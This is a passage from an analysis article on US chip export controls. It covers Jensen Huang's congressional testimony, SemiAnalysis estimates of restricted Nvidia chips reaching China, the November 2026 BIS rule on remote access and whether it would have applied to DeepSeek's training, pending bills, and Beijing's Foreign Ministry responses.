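Commerce's files could help to settle it. Gioino (2026) reported in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that a Republican senator had demanded the department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what the government had told the company. Members of both parties wanted to know whether officials had contacted Nvidia about Megaspeed. Nvidia could hardly plead ignorance if Commerce had warned it before the sales, and senators would want an explanation if Commerce had given no warning. The Banking Committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not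 appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### What the testimony means for the DeepSeek allegation

Huang did not say in the quoted remarks which generation of chips smugglers had moved or who had received them. Curi's account of the House interview does not mention DeepSeek, but it covers only a small part of the 11 hours of questioning. The two committees released the full transcript on 4 December, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

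Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, opened with two problems that match the main explanations for DeepSeek's access to chips: the diversion of chips to Chinese-owned companies, and Chinese developers' remote use of chips in places like Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Scott did not name DeepSeek or any other developer in the opening statement (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

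The testimony therefore adds no direct evidence about DeepSeek, but it removes an argument against the February allegation. In December 2025, people who doubted the smuggling story could cite Nvidia, which knew its market well and had called the story far-fetched. A year later, Nvidia's chief executive believed that smuggling was happening, although he did not endorse the story about phantom data centers.

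### How many restricted chips are in China?

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that China has received enough restricted Nvidia chips to need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. Part of its method, explained in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), is to compare the number of chips that leave factories with the number it can find in data centers outside China. For years it has found too few there.

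A Blackwell chip needs roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and a Hopper chip perhaps 1.5. At those rates, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 750,000 Blackwells or a million Hoppers. DePue's best estimate for V4-Pro was 2,000 to 2,500 chips, so if SemiAnalysis is even roughly right, DeepSeek would have needed at most about a third of one percent of the supply.

Much of the firm's data is private, but Nanos and colleagues also use public trade statistics. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. Taiwan records where a shipment goes first, while China records where the goods were made. A server that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore counts as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and an import from Taiwan in China's.

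The size of the gap proves little, since ordinary servers that need no licence can take the same route and fall in the same customs category. The prices are better evidence, because the servers from Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers usually cost. Nanos and colleagues conclude that many must contain AI chips, and estimate the trade visible in public data at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, $11 billion would be 27,500 servers with 220,000 chips.

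There are several reasons to be careful with these numbers. SemiAnalysis sells the data behind them, so it benefits from attention to the subject. Average prices can't identify a chip or show who bought it. Nanos and colleagues think the largest flow to China is chips re-exported from the United States. Some of those could be lawful, because H200s sold under licence pass through American laboratories for testing, but very few licensed H200s had shipped by July, so they probably explain only a small part of the total.

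The timing also makes the trade figures less useful for judging the February allegation. Average prices rose sharply in 2026, and DeepSeek released V4 in April, when most of its training must have been over. The rise is better evidence about the chips available for DeepSeek's next model.

China's figures come from importers' customs declarations, so they would probably omit or misprice the dismantled servers that The Information described in December 2025. But if SemiAnalysis has read the data correctly, much of the trade is fairly open on the Chinese side, and traders need to deceive only the American authorities.

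### The rule on remote access

On 15 November BIS announced a rule against renting Blackwells abroad, the other main route to the chips, and it took effect on 19 November. Commerce had been working on the rule for some time. According to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, the rule could help the department answer its critics.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, not the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to the bureau's own announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen a BIS rule written outside BIS (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). It is odd for an agency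 to announce that others wrote its rule, and BIS did not explain why it did. The White House may have lost patience with Commerce, or BIS may have wanted others to take responsibility for the result.

The main terms are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, adds the technical limits:

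- **Customers.** The rule covers companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, is one.
- **Suppliers.** Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data center will use them to give such companies a "significant" amount of computing power. BIS will consider each application on its merits, with no presumption of denial.
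- **Later changes.** If a data center buys chips for other customers and then starts serving Chinese ones above the limit, its owner or operator needs a licence.
- **Existing services.** Data centers that already served Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence "or face future export restrictions".
- **Exemption.** Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on a social network or products in an online shop, need no licence.

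The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, unless the company receiving them is American. BIS chose these countries because it thinks the risk of diversion there is unusually high. This requirement addresses smuggling more than renting. A licensing officer would have to approve a shipment before a shell company in Malaysia received any servers, though the company could lie to the officer as it had lied to inspectors.

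| How a Chinese company might use Blackwells | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Ship them into China | Licence needed; presumption of denial | No change |
| Buy them through a foreign subsidiary | Licence needed, as BIS confirmed in May | No change |
| Rent a large number abroad | No general ban | Supplier needs a licence |
| Rent a small number abroad | No general ban | Still allowed below the limit |
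| Use a data center in the United States | Allowed | Apparently still allowed |

The last row comes from Nanos and colleagues, who point out that a Chinese company can lawfully build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad. Because the chips never leave the United States, a rule about exporting and transferring them does not obviously apply.

### Would the rule have stopped DeepSeek?

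A supplier needs a licence once the chips it provides to Chinese companies exceed a total processing performance of 12,000,000 at one data center or across several that work as a single system. A GB200 scores 40,000, so the limit is 300 chips, a little over four of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The limit for H200s is about 760 chips.

DePue's estimate for V4-Pro is roughly seven or eight times the limit. Under the earlier assumptions, 300 GB200s would take about 14 months to complete V4-Pro's main training stage. So if DeepSeek rented the chips for V4-Pro abroad, the rule would have required its supplier to apply for a licence.

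V4-Flash needed only about a quarter as much computation, some 790,000 GPU-hours, which 300 GB200s could finish in around 110 days. A Chinese developer could therefore still train a model of that size on rented Blackwells without anyone needing a licence, although experiments and post-training would take extra time.

The rule's duties fall mainly on whoever supplies the chips. DeepSeek would not have to apply for anything, and a data center that missed the February deadline would risk losing future shipments. That threat is serious for a company that plans to expand but weaker for one that already has all the chips it wants. BIS also says it may add foreigners who take part in evasion to the Entity List, and those foreigners could include a Chinese customer.

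Morrison Foerster notes that BIS's rule includes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies remotely. Renting Blackwells in Malaysia had looked like the most clearly lawful explanation for V4. If BIS now takes a stricter view of past arrangements, such a rental would carry more legal risk for DeepSeek's supplier than it seemed to in February, though a court might not agree with BIS.

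If the chips were in Inner Mongolia, the new limits on remote access are irrelevant, because sending them there without a licence was already illegal.

Suppliers reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Some data center operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had put loans for related projects on hold. *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026), an AFP report in the Deccan Chronicle, named DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai as developers whose progress the fallout could slow. The experts AFP consulted expected a short-term chip shortage and a stronger incentive for Beijing to develop its own chips.

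### The bills in Congress

Two related bills were still pending on 4 December. The Remote Access Security Act had passed the House, and supporters of the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, hoped to add it to the annual defence bill.

The new rule already does much of what the first bill is meant to do, but a law expressly giving BIS power over remote access would make the restrictions harder to challenge in court. Existing export law covers the movement of goods. To regulate rented chips, BIS had to attach its conditions to the physical chips and treat a data center's change of customers as a kind of transfer, and a data center could challenge that reasoning.

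A law is also harder to suspend than a rule. The AI Diffusion Rule was never enforced. The administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, but formally rescinded it only in this new rule. The administration had also suspended its own rule restricting exports to affiliates of companies on the Entity List. Lutnick described that suspension in April as part of the balance of the trade agreement with China. It was due to end on 9 November 2026, the week before Trump was to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it until 10 January 2027. The remote-access rule could become a bargaining chip in the same way.

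### Beijing's two answers on 12 November

At the Foreign Ministry's briefing on 12 November, a reporter asked Mao Ning about reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University had obtained several H200s despite US export controls. "I am not aware of the specific situation you mentioned," she said, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). She said China's position on US chip exports was consistent, and objected to overstretching the concept of national security, to "discriminatory lists" and to the suppression of Chinese institutions.

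Her February answer about DeepSeek and Blackwell chips had the same two parts. Both times, she neither confirmed nor denied that the buyer had the chips.

The university's case was easier to check than DeepSeek's. A week later Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reported documentary evidence of such purchases. The Chinese government could presumably have asked a university what it had bought. Mao may still not have known about a handful of chips at the time, but the same reply in both cases suggests that this was the ministry's standard response to questions about restricted chips.

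Beijing had already called the spying claims "groundless speculation" and an attempt to smear China. On 12 November, Mao told the US to stop "fabricating such 'spy' narratives" as a pretext for a technological blockade, and said that China's progress came from its own innovation and open cooperation.

The same spokesperson flatly rejected the spying accusation and avoided the other one on the same day. The ministry may have been readier to deny the spying claim because it was about the Chinese state itself. That can't be the whole explanation, because Beijing had also rejected claims that private companies were distilling American models.
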